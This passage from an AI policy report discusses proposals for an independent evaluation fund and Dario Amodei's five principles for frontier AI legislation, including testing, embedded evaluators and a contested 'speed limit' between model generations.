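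The fund could create new problems. American drug regulators risked losing part of their budget if they reviewed drugs too slowly, so an AI fund should not depend on meeting deadlines. A government that assigned evaluators could also exclude some for political reasons. The Trump administration asked companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute, which shows that this could happen.

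### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei called in June 2026 for the government to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. In November, Amodei outlined five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

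- **Risk assessment:** Companies would assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Outsiders would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- **A speed limit:** Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
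- **Pacing:** Companies could not train or release models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The power to block a model would be the biggest change, because a company could no longer overrule a bad result. Assessments at the start of training would also catch some dangers that a test before launch would miss. But the law would still need clear thresholds, and Anthropic's experience shows how hard those are to write.

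The speed limit has drawn the most criticism. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for now. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) linked the difference to investor pressure. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate and considered a case in which Claude reaches a critical level of ability after six more generations. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

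A fixed wait becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up. A two-week wait adds 8% to a model generation that takes six months, but 50% to one that takes four weeks. Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. A leading company may benefit from rules that hold back its rivals. However, Amodei's proposals would also let a government stop Anthropic's models, and they would not apply to smaller companies far behind the frontier.

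Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and he opposes any rule that would protect a company from lawsuits merely because it complied with the law. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees on both points. Liability would give a company a reason to keep looking for flaws after it passed the required tests, although it could not make a company pay for a disaster that bankrupted it.
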